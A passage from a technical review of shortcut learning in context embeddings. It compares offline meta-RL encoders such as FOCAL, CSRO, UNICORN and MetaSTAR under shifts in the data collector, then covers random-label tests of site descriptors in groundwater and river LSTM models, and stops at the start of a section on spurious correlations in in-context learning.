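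CORRO's generator can produce believable outcomes for other tasks only if the recordings of different tasks overlap. When Li and colleagues trained on Ant-Dir data of a single quality, CORRO's unshifted return was 1 with random data, 8 with medium data and −4 with expert data, while FOCAL's was 67, 171 and 229. Li and colleagues suspect that medium and expert collectors rarely visit the same states in different tasks, while random data look too alike across tasks. If they are right, CORRO lacks the overlap it needs when the collector for each task behaves differently.

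CORRO's scores also fit badly with the information decomposition that Li and colleagues use to explain them. The decomposition implies that FOCAL should be less robust than CORRO, but in their table FOCAL has the higher return under shift on five of the six problems. CORRO lost fewer points than FOCAL only on ant direction.

**CSRO** (Yunkai Gao and others, 2023) keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty on traces of behaviour:

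L_FOCAL + λ ( log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − average over j of log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ).

Here q is a helper network that guesses the embedding from states and actions alone. The penalty is high when the guess matches the correct embedding better than it matches those of other tasks, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training with this penalty removes from the embedding whatever could be inferred from states and actions. This assumes that q guesses well and that states and actions contain nothing the embedding should keep. The second assumption fails when tasks differ in their physics, because the states then also reflect the task. The second assumption is also doubtful for the ant, because even an embedding based only on rewards is penalized, as in the slot-machine example.

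The table shows mixed results. Under shift, CSRO beat FOCAL on ant direction, Hopper and arm reaching, but lost to it on the other three problems. On cheetah direction, CSRO's return fell by 722, compared with 325 for FOCAL without the penalty.

**ER-TRL** has the same aim but reverses the guess. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator to imitate the collectors' actions, given the state, the embedding and some random noise. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the imitations from recorded actions, and the two improve by competing. The encoder's loss then includes the term

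−½ log det Σ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the generated actions and its determinant measures how widely they spread. Minimising the term makes the spread larger. If the imitated actions vary widely even for someone who knows z, then z reveals little about what the collector would do. A distance loss like FOCAL's keeps the tasks apart.

The method relies on the generator imitating accurately while the encoder keeps changing, so Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues update the generator more often than the encoder. They criticise CSRO for assuming that embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, but their own formula for the spread assumes that actions do. They report some evidence that the penalty works for the intended reason. It helped more in environments where the expert collectors differed more in their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.75 on familiar ranges of tasks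 and 0.69 on new ones. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058 and 0.086).

**UNICORN**, as an algorithm, asks the embedding to help predict outcomes. A decoder network receives the state, the action and z, and predicts the reward and next state. The loss is

−log p(r, s′ | s, a, z) + (α / (1 − α)) L_FOCAL,

with α setting the balance. The decoder gets states and actions for free, so z gains nothing by repeating them. As with the slot machines, an encoder can still use them to recognise the task and so help to predict its outcomes. When a context is long enough for either the heading or the rewards to identify the task, the prediction loss can be equally low whichever clue the encoder uses. UNICORN therefore assumes that training will favour the outcomes, although its loss does not guarantee it.

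Removing information indiscriminately did not work. Li and colleagues trained a version of UNICORN with only the prediction loss, and it scored 220 on Ant-Dir before the shift and 200 after it. They then added a penalty that pulls every embedding towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information of any kind the embedding can carry. As they raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5, the return fell from 215 to 162 before the shift and from 189 to 143 after it.

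Another variant trains the encoder only to name the task, which should encourage it to use any habit that reveals the collector. Contrary to what the slot machine example would suggest, its score on Ant-Dir fell only 11 points, from 250 to 239. The default data include beginners as well as experts, which weakens the link between task and habit, but this probably doesn't fully explain the small drop, because the score fell only from 247 to 229 on expert data alone. Ant-Dir gives feedback at every step, so the rewards may have been an easier clue to the task than the collector's habits.

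### Repairs that change the data

Two other fixes change the samples and leave the encoder's loss as it is. **IDAQ**, which Jianhao Wang and others proposed in 2023, filters the context when the agent is deployed. As Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues describe it (they write IDAC), the agent measures how unfamiliar each trajectory is, for instance by how badly a group of learned models predicts it, and discards those above a threshold, so the encoder receives only contexts like those in its training data.

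Such a filter leaves the shortcut in z and discards the samples on which the shortcut would fail. On the slot machines, it could keep a long sample from machine 1 in which most pulls are of L, and discard one in which most are of R, because no training record shows R paying that often. An encoder that reads only the lever would then be right again. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues object that the filter needs extra interaction with the task and depends heavily on the threshold. In an unfamiliar task, every trajectory may look unusual, in which case the filter rejects them all.

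**Reward relabelling** changes the training data instead, by pairing recorded trajectories with other tasks' rewards. It is the form of policy replaying that Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar use when the reward rules are known. For example, a trajectory of an ant walking north appears in the data for "go north" with high rewards and in the data for "go south" with low ones. If every trajectory appears under every task, the ant's heading no longer identifies the task.

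Relabelling addresses the artefact most directly of these repairs. But it could apply to only four of the six problems above, because relabelling a reward cannot show how a heavier hopper would have landed. Li and colleagues tested a method by Dorfman and colleagues on Ant-Dir, where its score fell from 206 to 187, but they used a version without access to the reward rules.

### Predicting further ahead

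Two methods from 2026 extend UNICORN's idea of judging the embedding by its predictions. Both use a world model, a network that learns to forecast what happens next in a task, to predict a compressed code of the next state, called a latent state.

At each step, Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, uses a transformer to predict the latent code of the next observation from the codes of past observations and the actions taken. Each observation includes the previous reward. A summary of the whole history is used as z. The total loss is L_WM + λ L_FOCAL, and the main prediction term in L_WM measures how far the predicted code is from the code of the actual next observation. As in UNICORN, the model receives the actions as input and is not rewarded for predicting them. MetaSTAR assumes that tasks differ in what follows an action, and that the recorded data contain enough examples to learn these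 differences.

The test compares recorded contexts with ones that the agent collects itself in the new task, which is closer to real use. In the published procedure for MetaSTAR, the agent begins with random actions and computes z from the result. On Ant-Dir, MetaSTAR's return fell from 236 with recorded contexts to 230 with self-collected ones, while FOCAL's fell from 194 to 115. On cheetah speed, MetaSTAR's return fell from −33 to −60, slightly below the −57 for FOCAL and −56 for UNICORN with self-collected contexts.

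On a sparse-reward version of the cheetah-speed task, MetaSTAR scored 260 against CORRO's 216. Qian and colleagues credit MetaSTAR with 296 in this comparison, but their table lists 296 as its score with recorded contexts. In another sparse-reward task, where a point has to find a hidden goal, MetaSTAR dropped from 42 to 21 and UNICORN from 40 to 6. Part of these drops probably has nothing to do with shortcuts, because random movement may never reach the goal, leaving no reward in the context for any encoder to use.

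MetaSTAR also changes how the agent learns to act. It adds imagined experience from the world model and lowers the value of actions that the recordings do not support. Removing L_WM reduced returns in most environments, so the forecasting matters. Removing the value penalty also reduced returns in many of them, so a comparison of MetaSTAR with UNICORN measures more than the quality of z.

Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, forecast several steps instead of one. Let x be the latent state and x̂ its forecast. Their loss is

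Σₕ γʰ ( ‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + ‖R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ‖² ),

where D forecasts the next latent state and R the reward. The sum covers five steps, and γ = 0.99 gives later ones slightly less weight. Each forecast feeds into the next, so an embedding that misjudges the task's physics a little produces errors that build up. The loss favours a z that keeps what matters over several steps, but it has no term against traces of the collector. Nakhaei and colleagues also test it together with a contrastive loss that separates the tasks.

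On a cheetah whose body length and target speed both vary, the multi-step loss separated the two factors within z more cleanly than one-step prediction of the raw state did. Combining it with the contrastive loss gave the best embeddings overall and improved returns on new tasks. Their baseline "UNICORN-SUP" uses only prediction, whereas Li and colleagues use that name for the variant that identifies the task. The agent collects its own context in all these tests, so the results do not isolate the effect of changing the collector.

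Their theory divides the error in an agent's estimated return into three parts: information missing from the latent state, errors in the world model, and task information missing from z. When they estimated the three during training, the error from z was the largest in most experiments, which supports the field's focus on the encoder. However, the theory's bound on the error in estimated return is very loose. It multiplies forecast errors by γR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward, and at γ = 0.99 that is 9,900 R_max. A forecast error of 0.01 therefore permits an error of 99 R_max, although no return can exceed 100 R_max.

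### Does the distance loss keep behaviour out or let it in?

Qian and colleagues expect FOCAL's loss to make MetaSTAR's embedding depend less on behaviour, while by the analysis of Li and colleagues it may do the opposite. The two claims are compatible once the information about behaviour has been split by task. With M for the task and X_b for the states and actions,

I(Z; X_b) = I(Z; X_b | M) + [ I(Z; M) − I(Z; M | X_b) ].

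The term I(Z; X_b | M) measures the traces of behaviour that vary within a single task, such as whether a beginner or an expert made the recording. FOCAL reduces it by pulling together samples from the same task. The expression in square brackets measures the traces of behaviour that differ between tasks, which FOCAL can increase by pushing samples from different tasks apart. In the slot-machine example, a vector that records only the lever carries 1 bit about behaviour. Of this, 0.469 bits vary within a machine, and the other 0.531 bits distinguish the machines and cause errors when the collectors swap places.

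Qian and colleagues' theorem bounds only the variation within a task: if the forecasting loss is at most ε, then I(Z; X_b | M) ≤ ε. Suppose each slot-machine collector had pulled only one lever. A vector that records the lever would then be constant within each machine, so I(Z; X_b | M) would be zero, but the vector would still be wrong every time after a swap.

They also derive the stronger result that any two behaviour policies on the same task produce nearly the same distribution of embeddings. The proof assumes that the encoder's output stays close to one distribution per task for any behaviour policy. Training can enforce this only for the policies in the recordings, so a swap test still has to check whether the assumption holds for a new policy.

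The experiments slightly favour Li and colleagues' view. On Ant-Dir, UNICORN lost 9% of its return under shift with the prediction loss alone and 12% with FOCAL's loss added, while FOCAL alone lost 20%. The standard deviations, between 9 and 29 points, are too large for the difference between 9% and 12% to mean much. The combined loss also had the highest return after the shift, at 236 against 200 and 173, so it may be worth using even if it lets the embedding encode some information about the policy that collected the context. Qian and colleagues varied its weight on one problem and found that it mostly changed how fast training converged.

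A plot by Li and colleagues complicates their account. They let many different policies collect contexts in each Ant-Dir task and projected the embeddings onto two dimensions. FOCAL's vectors still appeared well grouped by task, better than UNICORN's, although FOCAL's returns were much lower. An encoder that relied only on the heading should not have grouped them this way. Li and colleagues suspect that FOCAL separates all tasks equally and so fails to capture what similar tasks have in common. That would make it more like a source identifier than an embedding of the collector's habits.

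Qian and colleagues present similar plots, which show tight groups for MetaSTAR, as evidence that it is invariant to behaviour. However, FOCAL's example shows that tight groups can occur with poor returns, and Nakhaei and colleagues caution that such projections are qualitative and sensitive to their settings. Qian and colleagues also made a more informative check by measuring distances between embeddings. They found that cheetah tasks with similar target speeds lay close together, which arbitrary labels would not produce.

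### When other groups repeat the comparison

Three groups have tested overlapping sets of encoders on Ant-Dir. The table gives the return before and after the change of context, and the share of the return that remains. Only the shares can be compared between columns, and only with caution. Li and colleagues collected context with policies from all the tasks, while in the other two columns the agent collected its own.

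| | Li and colleagues | Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 217 → 173 (80%) | 61 → 42 (70%) | 194 → 115 (59%) |
| CORRO | 148 → 120 (81%) | not tested | 183 → 149 (81%) |
| CSRO | 276 → 233 (84%) | 65 → 55 (84%) | 141 → 109 (77%) |
| UNICORN | 267 → 236 (88%) | 62 → 41 (66%) | 210 → 140 (67%) |
| ER-TRL | not tested | 69 → 54 (78%) | not tested |
| MetaSTAR | not tested | not tested | 236 → 230 (97%) |

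UNICORN kept the largest share in its inventors' test and about two thirds in each of the others. In the test by Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues, it did no better than FOCAL, the method it was meant to improve on. CORRO came last of the four methods under shift in one study and first of the same four in another. Even if self-collected contexts are a harder test, that would not explain why the order changes. The ranking of the repairs evidently depends on details that the theory leaves out.

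Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues also tested Offline PEARL, an older design with no special protection against behaviour, which trains the encoder only through the agent's estimates of future reward. They scaled returns so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On Ant-Goal, where the ant has to reach a point, they placed the test goals further away than any in training. With recorded contexts, Offline PEARL scored 82.16, ER-TRL 79.14 and CSRO 52.05. Only Offline PEARL's lead over CSRO exceeds the variation between runs.

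The ranking of the methods changed when the agents collected their own contexts. Offline PEARL's return fell to 20.07 and ER-TRL's to 49.15, so ER-TRL's protection helped in the situation it was designed for. CSRO, which adds a penalty on behaviour to FOCAL, still scored lower than FOCAL (26.45 against 29.23). ER-TRL lost over a third of its return, and on Ant-Dir with directions outside the training range, it lost about half (54.86 to 27.63).

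Offline PEARL did beat ER-TRL under shift on Humanoid-Dir, where a two-legged robot has to walk in a given direction. On new directions it scored 59.43 against 53.39, and switching to self-collected contexts had lowered its score by less than two points. Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues tried to predict the correct direction from each method's embeddings. For Offline PEARL on this robot, linear and nonlinear regression both gave the same large error, 1.3596 radians, with no variation to four decimal places, as they would if the embedding never changed.

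If so, the agent was ignoring its context, and a change of collector could not hurt it. It may have scored well because the standard humanoid also earns reward for staying upright, which takes no knowledge of the direction. On Ant-Dir, Offline PEARL's return also barely changed, from 28.66 to 29.09 on familiar directions, but it was the lowest of all the methods. A small drop after a change of collector is good evidence only if the agent also does well and a wrong context would have made it do worse.

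### How far the robot experiments reach

All of these robots are simulated, and the agents receive exact states instead of camera images. Most of the tasks use a few bodies (ant, cheetah, hopper, walker, humanoid) and vary the goal, mass or friction. Nakhaei and colleagues add a large set of robot-arm tasks, and report that entirely new kinds of environment remain difficult for every method. Each average is over three to six training runs.

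The inventors of these methods did most of the testing themselves. Lanqing Li is the first author of both FOCAL and UNICORN, and ER-TRL shares authors with the temporal-consistency method. Neither of the 2026 papers lists ER-TRL, the strongest earlier penalty on behaviour, among its main baselines, so no result compares it with the newest methods.

The collectors are also artificial. Within each study, the same learning algorithm produced all of them, and they differ mainly in their task and training time. Human operators or laboratories would also differ in their instruments. Like the river gauges' time-zone offset, a sensor's error enters the recorded outcomes. Knowing that error improves the predictions, so CORRO, UNICORN and the two world-model methods would encourage the encoder to store it.

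## Replacing the context with random labels: river and groundwater models

Hydrologists can keep a river's records and replace the context embedding, though they cannot swap the collector of those records as researchers do with simulated robots. If they replace each site's description with a fixed list of random numbers and a newly trained model forecasts just as well, then good forecasts required only a way to tell the sites apart. Researchers have tried this with groundwater wells and rivers, and the result depends on whether the test sites were in the training data.

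### The network and its score

Nearly all of these studies use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which works through a weather record one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Such a memory suits rivers because snow that falls in January may not reach the gauge until May. At each step t the network updates its memory c by

c[t] = f[t] ⊙ c[t−1] + i[t] ⊙ g[t].

Here g[t] is new information, i[t] controls how much of it enters the memory, and f[t] controls how much of the old memory stays. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Kratzert and colleagues used a memory with 256 entries and gave the model 270 days of weather for each forecast.

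The network also receives fixed attributes of each site, called descriptors. If these are appended to each day's weather data, they can influence every part of the update. In the entity-aware LSTM of Kratzert and colleagues, the descriptors alone set i, so it stays constant over time for each river.

Hydrologists score the forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_m[t] − Q_o[t])² / Σ(Q_o[t] − Q̄_o)²,

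where Q_m is the modelled flow, Q_o the observed flow and Q̄_o the river's average observed flow. A score of 0.73 means that the squared error is 27% of what one would get by always predicting the average. The score has no lower limit, so a few disastrous rivers can drag down the mean, and most river studies report the median river.

### Two results from 2019

Without descriptors, the LSTM of Kratzert and colleagues reached a median of 0.59 on known rivers. Appending 27 descriptors to the weather inputs raised this to 0.73, and the entity-aware version reached 0.71. The descriptors helped most where the network had failed badly. Without them, it did no better than predicting the river's average flow on 28 of the 531 rivers. Adding them reduced that number to two or three.

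Kratzert and colleagues concluded that the descriptors contain information that helps to distinguish how different rivers respond to rain. That is true, but a river's name would also distinguish it from the others. They also found that the similarities between rivers in the learned embedding agreed with hydrological knowledge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the embedding is a smooth function of the descriptors. Two rivers with nearly the same soil, climate and vegetation therefore get nearly the same vector, even if the network has learned nothing about soil.

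Shalev and colleagues replaced the descriptors with a learned table that has one row of numbers per river, and the median was again 0.73. It was also 0.73 when the network received both. Their explanation is that nine years of daily weather and flow let training recover whatever the descriptors would have contributed. It is equally possible that the network needed only an identifier for each river.

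The learned rows cannot settle the question because training can change them. It may give similar rivers similar rows, which then describe the rivers, or it may scatter the rows so that they only identify each river. Training cannot change fixed random numbers, so it cannot turn them into descriptions.

### What a random label can show

Random labels only identify the sites, so any improvement over a model without descriptors must come from telling the sites apart. If random labels do as well as real descriptors on known sites, identifying the site is enough to reach that score. The model with real descriptors may still use them for more than identification, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways. When training records are long, even a good description of the site may add little to the score.

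The difference can show on new sites, but one has to be careful about what to compare. A random label at a new site can be worse than no label at all, because the network responds to it as it learned to respond to similar numbers in training. Real descriptors may therefore beat random ones and still do more harm than good. To find out whether they help, researchers also need a version trained without any descriptors. (These comparisons are part of a longer testing protocol.)

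Xiang Li, Ankush Khandelwal and others used random vectors in river forecasting in 2022. According to later accounts, the vectors performed about as well as physical descriptors of American river basins, and sometimes better.

### 108 wells in Germany

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024), in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, made all of these comparisons for groundwater, using weekly water levels from 108 wells across Germany. The network predicted each level from 52 weeks of rain, temperature and humidity, plus a smooth seasonal curve, and was tested on data from 2012 to 2015.

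One version received 18 environmental descriptors, including soil type, land cover, distance to the nearest stream and average climate. These come from nationwide maps and weather data, so they are available even where there is no well. Another version received nine time-series features, such as the strength of the yearly cycle and how long high levels last, calculated from each well's own levels up to 2011. For the random versions, the researchers gave each well either 18 or nine random whole numbers from 0 to 9, to match the sizes of the two real sets. The last version received only the weather.

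For the new-well test, they divided the wells into ten groups and predicted each group with networks trained on the other nine. They repeated everything from ten random starting points.

The 2024 paper reported that every version with descriptors averaged below 0.7 on new wells, with little difference between real and random ones. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2025), in *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”*, traced part of that result to a coding error. In the new-well runs, one line of code had matched wells with the wrong wells' descriptors. These are the corrected average scores:

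| Descriptors | Known wells | New wells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental descriptors | 0.821 | 0.711 |
| 9 time-series features | 0.823 | 0.800 |
| 18 random numbers | 0.822 | 0.687 |
| 9 random numbers | 0.814 | 0.662 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.732 |

On known wells, random numbers did as well as real descriptors, and both versions scored about 0.08 to 0.09 higher than the weather-only version. At one well, the versions with descriptors or random numbers scored above 0.8, but the weather-only version scored 0.169. At another, every version scored above 0.8. Heudorfer and colleagues think this second well responds to the weather in an average way, so the network can predict it accurately without identifying it.

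On new wells, the version with environmental descriptors scored slightly below the weather-only version. The version with 18 random numbers scored lower still, as expected if the network was responding to meaningless labels. The gap between these two versions is only 0.024, and the scores of individual training runs vary by more than that. The corrected figures still support the original conclusion that the network used the environmental descriptors mainly to identify wells.

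The time-series features gave a different result. On known wells, they scored almost the same as random numbers (0.823 against 0.822). On new wells, they scored 0.800, which is 0.068 above the weather-only version and more than 0.1 above either set of random numbers. The network had learned how these features relate to a well's behaviour, but the known-well test did not show this.

The coding error also provides an unplanned control. The time-series version scored 0.691 on new wells when the features were matched to the wrong wells, and the same network design scored 0.800 with the right features.

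Heudorfer and colleagues say that the correction leaves their overall conclusions unchanged. Their main interest is predicting groundwater where nobody has measured it, and the time-series features do not exist there. But the correction matters a good deal for shortcut learning, because the 2024 paper concluded that all the descriptors it tested served only as identifiers, and this no longer holds for the time-series features.

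Two details make the new-well test easier than a forecast for a place with no measurements. The researchers rescaled each well's levels by that well's own average and spread, so the network never had to predict how high the water stood in metres. The time-series features also come from the same instrument as the levels in the test. One of these nine features measures abrupt jumps between years, which may reflect a break in the record as well as the behaviour of the aquifer. Some of the success at new wells could therefore come from artefacts that continued into the test years.

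Heudorfer and colleagues also shuffled one input at a time and measured how much the error grew. Shuffling any weather input increased the error far more than shuffling any single descriptor, and environmental descriptors had about the same effect as random ones. They take this as a sign that the network relies mostly on the weather. But if the 18 descriptors together identify a well, the other 17 still identify it when one is shuffled. Removing all 18, as in the weather-only version, lowered the known-well score from 0.82 to 0.735.

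A common argument for shared models is that a site with little data can benefit from the records of similar sites. In earlier work, separate models for each well averaged 0.813, slightly below the shared network. The shared network also beat the separate models when it was given random numbers, which contain no information about which wells are similar. Heudorfer and colleagues therefore largely rule out learning from similar wells as the reason, and suggest that the shared network may have gained from its extra weather inputs. It could also have gained from what all the wells have in common, which requires no information about similarity.

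### 531 rivers in the United States

The groundwater study had few sites and an unusual network, so *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) repeated the comparison on the 531 American river basins that Kratzert and colleagues had used. Heudorfer and colleagues note that hydrologists now treat almost any network with site descriptors as entity-aware, despite little proof that such networks use the descriptors to generalise.

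One version received the usual 27 descriptors of climate, soil, vegetation and terrain. Another received 30 numbers instead, the average and standard deviation of each of its 15 weather input series. The last received only the weather series. All three used an established LSTM design that processes descriptors and weather together. For the new-river test, the researchers trained on 80% of the rivers and predicted the other 20%, rotating until they had held out every river once.

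On known rivers, the version with the 27 descriptors matched the best published model, which has a median of about 0.80 when scored in the same way. On new rivers, the three versions scored between 0.639 and 0.690. In both tests, the version with the 27 descriptors scored highest, the one with weather summaries was close behind, and the weather-only version scored lowest. Only the weather-only version scored about as well on new rivers as on known ones.

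Real descriptors therefore still helped on new rivers, but by at most about 0.05, whereas the environmental descriptors for wells were slightly harmful. Predictions for many rivers were better without the 27 descriptors, and these rivers formed no regional pattern.

Heudorfer and colleagues suggest that the high scores on known rivers come from using the descriptors as a kind of identifier for single rivers or groups of rivers. They did not test random labels, so this is an inference from the drop in scores on new rivers. The weather summaries cannot stand in for random labels because they not only identify a river but also describe its climate, which affects flow everywhere.

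Without descriptors, the network still receives a year of weather before each forecast. The temperature and rainfall show whether a place is cold or dry, which in turn indicates something about its vegetation and soil. This helps explain how a network without descriptors could score about 0.64 on rivers it had never seen.

### Cutting down half the forest

Heudorfer and colleagues then changed a river's descriptors while keeping its weather the same. They chose 63 river basins where losing forest should increase the flow, since trees return much of the rain to the air. For each basin, they halved the forest share and lowered two measures of leaf and plant cover by 18%. They did not retrain the network, and they used versions trained without data from that basin.

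If the network used the descriptors only as names, altering three of the 27 numbers would have no consistent effect. The predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average, as expected, but the rise was statistically significant for only two of the five training runs. The predicted flow fell in 43% of the basins, and according to the large review of field experiments that Heudorfer and colleagues rely on, nobody has ever observed such a fall after forest loss.

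They read this as limited generalisation that is not very robust, but even that may overstate the evidence. With 63 basins, 43% means about 27 falls and 36 rises. If rises and falls were equally likely in each basin, at least 36 rises would still occur about one time in six. The average increase is better evidence than the count, but it varies greatly between training runs.

However, a wrong answer here does not prove that the network had learned only names. The training data compare forested places with bare ones but don't show the same place before and after felling. Forests tend to grow where there is plenty of rain, so a network could learn a link between forest and flow that works at every new river and still predict the wrong effect of cutting trees. Heudorfer and colleagues class prediction for a changed river basin as more demanding than prediction for an unseen one.

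### Strong forecasts with weak descriptors

Several groups have reported very good forecasts for unseen rivers. Kratzert and colleagues mention an early study in which an LSTM with descriptors predicted such rivers better, on average, than a traditional model that hydrologists had calibrated on each of them. Kratzert's group reported further successes later in 2019, as did Arsenault and others in 2023 and Nearing and others in 2024.

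These results do not conflict with the finding that descriptors add little, because an LSTM without descriptors can still beat a traditional model. On known rivers, Kratzert and colleagues' LSTM did better than two traditional models even without descriptors. Each traditional model was calibrated for the whole country at once, and their median scores were 0.31 and 0.53. Showing that the descriptors help requires comparing the same network with and without them on new rivers, as Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz did. They still advise forecasters to use all the available descriptors, since this gave the best scores in both tests.

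The reason the descriptors add so little is less clear. Heudorfer and colleagues partly attribute the groundwater results to the network's design. It processed the descriptors in a separate branch and combined them with the weather only after the LSTM had finished, so the descriptors could not change what the LSTM stored in its memory. The corrected figures weaken this explanation, because the same design made good use of the time-series features. The river study went through review before the correction appeared in April 2025, so its comparison with the groundwater results uses the old figures.

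Scarce and uncertain data are a more convincing reason in the groundwater case. Maps of the underground often fill in values between a few measured points, and neighbouring wells can behave very differently. The groundwater study used a soil map with 23 classes instead of an available one with more than 550, because hardly any of its 108 wells would have shared a class on the detailed map. If every well has its own soil class, a network cannot learn what the class means and can use it only to identify the well.

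For rivers, the likelier reason is that the descriptors are redundant. Heudorfer and colleagues found that the descriptors of terrain, vegetation and climate share a fair amount of information with the weather summaries. They also argue that a known river's records already contain everything about how it turns weather into flow, as long as conditions stay within the range of those records. Descriptors matter most where no flow record exists, but training only on measured rivers does little to make a network learn to use them.

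That leaves open whether networks need better descriptors or a better way of using the ones they have. Heudorfer and colleagues suspect they need both, as well as training data from a wider range of conditions.

### Learned descriptors in 2026

More recent work has tried replacing the usual descriptors with richer ones. AlphaEarth, a model from Google DeepMind, condenses satellite images into 64 numbers for every ten-metre square of land. *Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* averages these numbers over each of 671 American river basins and gives them to an LSTM in place of 17 conventional descriptors. The LSTM scored nearly the same with either input on known rivers, but did modestly but significantly better with AlphaEarth's numbers on new ones.

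This study did run the random-label control. Random vectors of 64 numbers scored about as well as the AlphaEarth vectors on known rivers, but on new rivers their median score fell to 0.137, against 0.612 for AlphaEarth. With a difference that large, the network cannot have been using the AlphaEarth vectors only as names for the rivers. Testing on known rivers alone would not have revealed the difference, as with the time-series features for wells.

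The main experiment has no version without descriptors, so it cannot show how much AlphaEarth adds to the weather data. The weather-only network of Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz scored about 0.64 on new rivers, slightly above AlphaEarth's 0.612. The scores are not directly comparable, because that network used weather data from three sources while the AlphaEarth study used one, and the rivers and test years differed.

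Basin2Vec, Talha and colleagues' encoder for weather and terrain maps, scored 0.460 on new rivers with an LSTM. They compared it with conventional descriptors and with three sets of vectors from general satellite or location models, but their main tests include neither random labels nor a version without descriptors. The table lists the new-site scores from all these studies. A dash marks a comparison missing from the main experiments, and only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

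| New sites and descriptors | Real descriptors | Random labels | No descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wells, environmental descriptors | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.732 |
| German wells, time-series features | 0.800 | 0.662 | 0.732 |
| 531 US rivers, conventional descriptors | about 0.69 | – | about 0.64 |
| 671 US rivers, AlphaEarth | 0.612 | 0.137 | – |
| 671 US rivers, Basin2Vec | 0.460 | – | – |

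Random labels worsened the river predictions far more than the groundwater predictions. Two differences between the studies probably contributed. The groundwater researchers had rescaled the levels in every well to the same average and spread, so a wrong label could not make the network predict a wildly wrong level. For rivers, a wrong label can lead the network to predict several times too much water. The river network also passed the vector through the LSTM together with the weather data, so a wrong label could affect the forecast in more ways.

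The missing controls matter most for Basin2Vec, because Talha and colleagues report a median score 3.5 times that of the strongest alternative. But in their tests with an LSTM, conventional descriptors scored only 0.071 on new rivers and AlphaEarth 0.079. Other researchers obtained roughly 0.69 and 0.612 with the same kinds of descriptors, and even random vectors scored 0.137 in the AlphaEarth study.

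Both 2026 studies used an LSTM, the same collection of 671 rivers and weather from the same source, so the AlphaEarth vectors are unlikely to account for a drop from 0.612 to 0.079. The networks in the Basin2Vec tests may have learned to use the other descriptors as names, or their training may have gone wrong in some other way. The choice of training error is probably not the explanation. Talha and colleagues used an ordinary squared error, whereas Kratzert and colleagues preferred a version that gives small, dry rivers more weight, but this choice hardly changed the median in Kratzert's tests on known rivers. Training the networks with random labels would show whether the weak alternatives did any better than names, and training them without descriptors would show whether 0.460 is an improvement on the weather alone.

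On known rivers, Talha and colleagues' LSTM scores ranged from 0.641 with AlphaEarth to 0.782 with Basin2Vec, although either set of vectors should be able to tell the rivers apart. Some identifiers may be easier for a network to use than others, much as ordinary classifiers tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. Equal scores on known sites therefore depend on the network and dataset, so one can't assume them in advance.

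The tests on new rivers could not detect an embedding that describes how the data were sampled, because all the American studies use the same collection of rivers, with flow measurements from the US Geological Survey and weather from the same few data products.

The AlphaEarth study did make its test harder in another way. It grouped the basins by their AlphaEarth vectors and left a whole group out of training, so the network had to make predictions for a new type of basin. In this test, AlphaEarth's advantage over conventional descriptors disappeared.

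More data of the same kind may not be enough to fix this. For each of 100 target rivers, the researchers trained separate networks on between 100 and 670 other rivers, adding the most similar rivers first. When they used AlphaEarth both to choose the rivers and to describe them, only 16% of the targets scored best with the full set, and about 60% scored best with 400 rivers or fewer. The researchers identified the best number afterwards from the target's flow record, which a forecaster would not have for an ungauged river.

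## Planting a shortcut in the examples: in-context learning

For a real river, nobody knows the correct context embedding, so replacing it with random labels only shows how much the score changes. Researchers know more when they build the task themselves, because they can plant a feature that predicts the label in the examples a model learns from, then break that link in the question the model has to answer. Many experiments of this kind use in-context learning.

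In-context learning is adaptation without any change to the model's weights. A transformer receives labelled examples followed by an unlabelled query,

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_q),

and predicts the label of x_q. A large language model can complete "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" with "small", and a user who wants translations instead only has to change the examples. The examples are the context, and one network does the work of both the context encoder and the predictor.

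### Task vectors

Training can produce something similar to a context embedding in such a network, even though nobody designs one into it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how to find it. Researchers run the model on a prompt with examples, copy its internal state at the last arrow, and insert that state at the same position in a prompt without examples, such as "big →". If the model still outputs "small", the copied state contains enough information about the task to produce the answer without the examples, and researchers call it a task vector.

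The paper's main conjecture is that a task vector works like a single representative example, formed as a weighted combination of the real ones. If so, it can convey only what one example could. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors remained noisy in transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data. The researchers got stronger vectors by adding a training loss for that purpose.

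### Birds and backgrounds

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues trained transformers to learn from examples that contain a known shortcut (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2024). Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, most landbirds have land behind them and most waterbirds have water. In every context, 10% of the birds of each kind had the unusual background. In the test, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird. A frozen image network, DINOv2, turned each picture into 768 numbers.

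The test pictures fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that relies on the background does well on the two common combinations and badly on the two rare ones.

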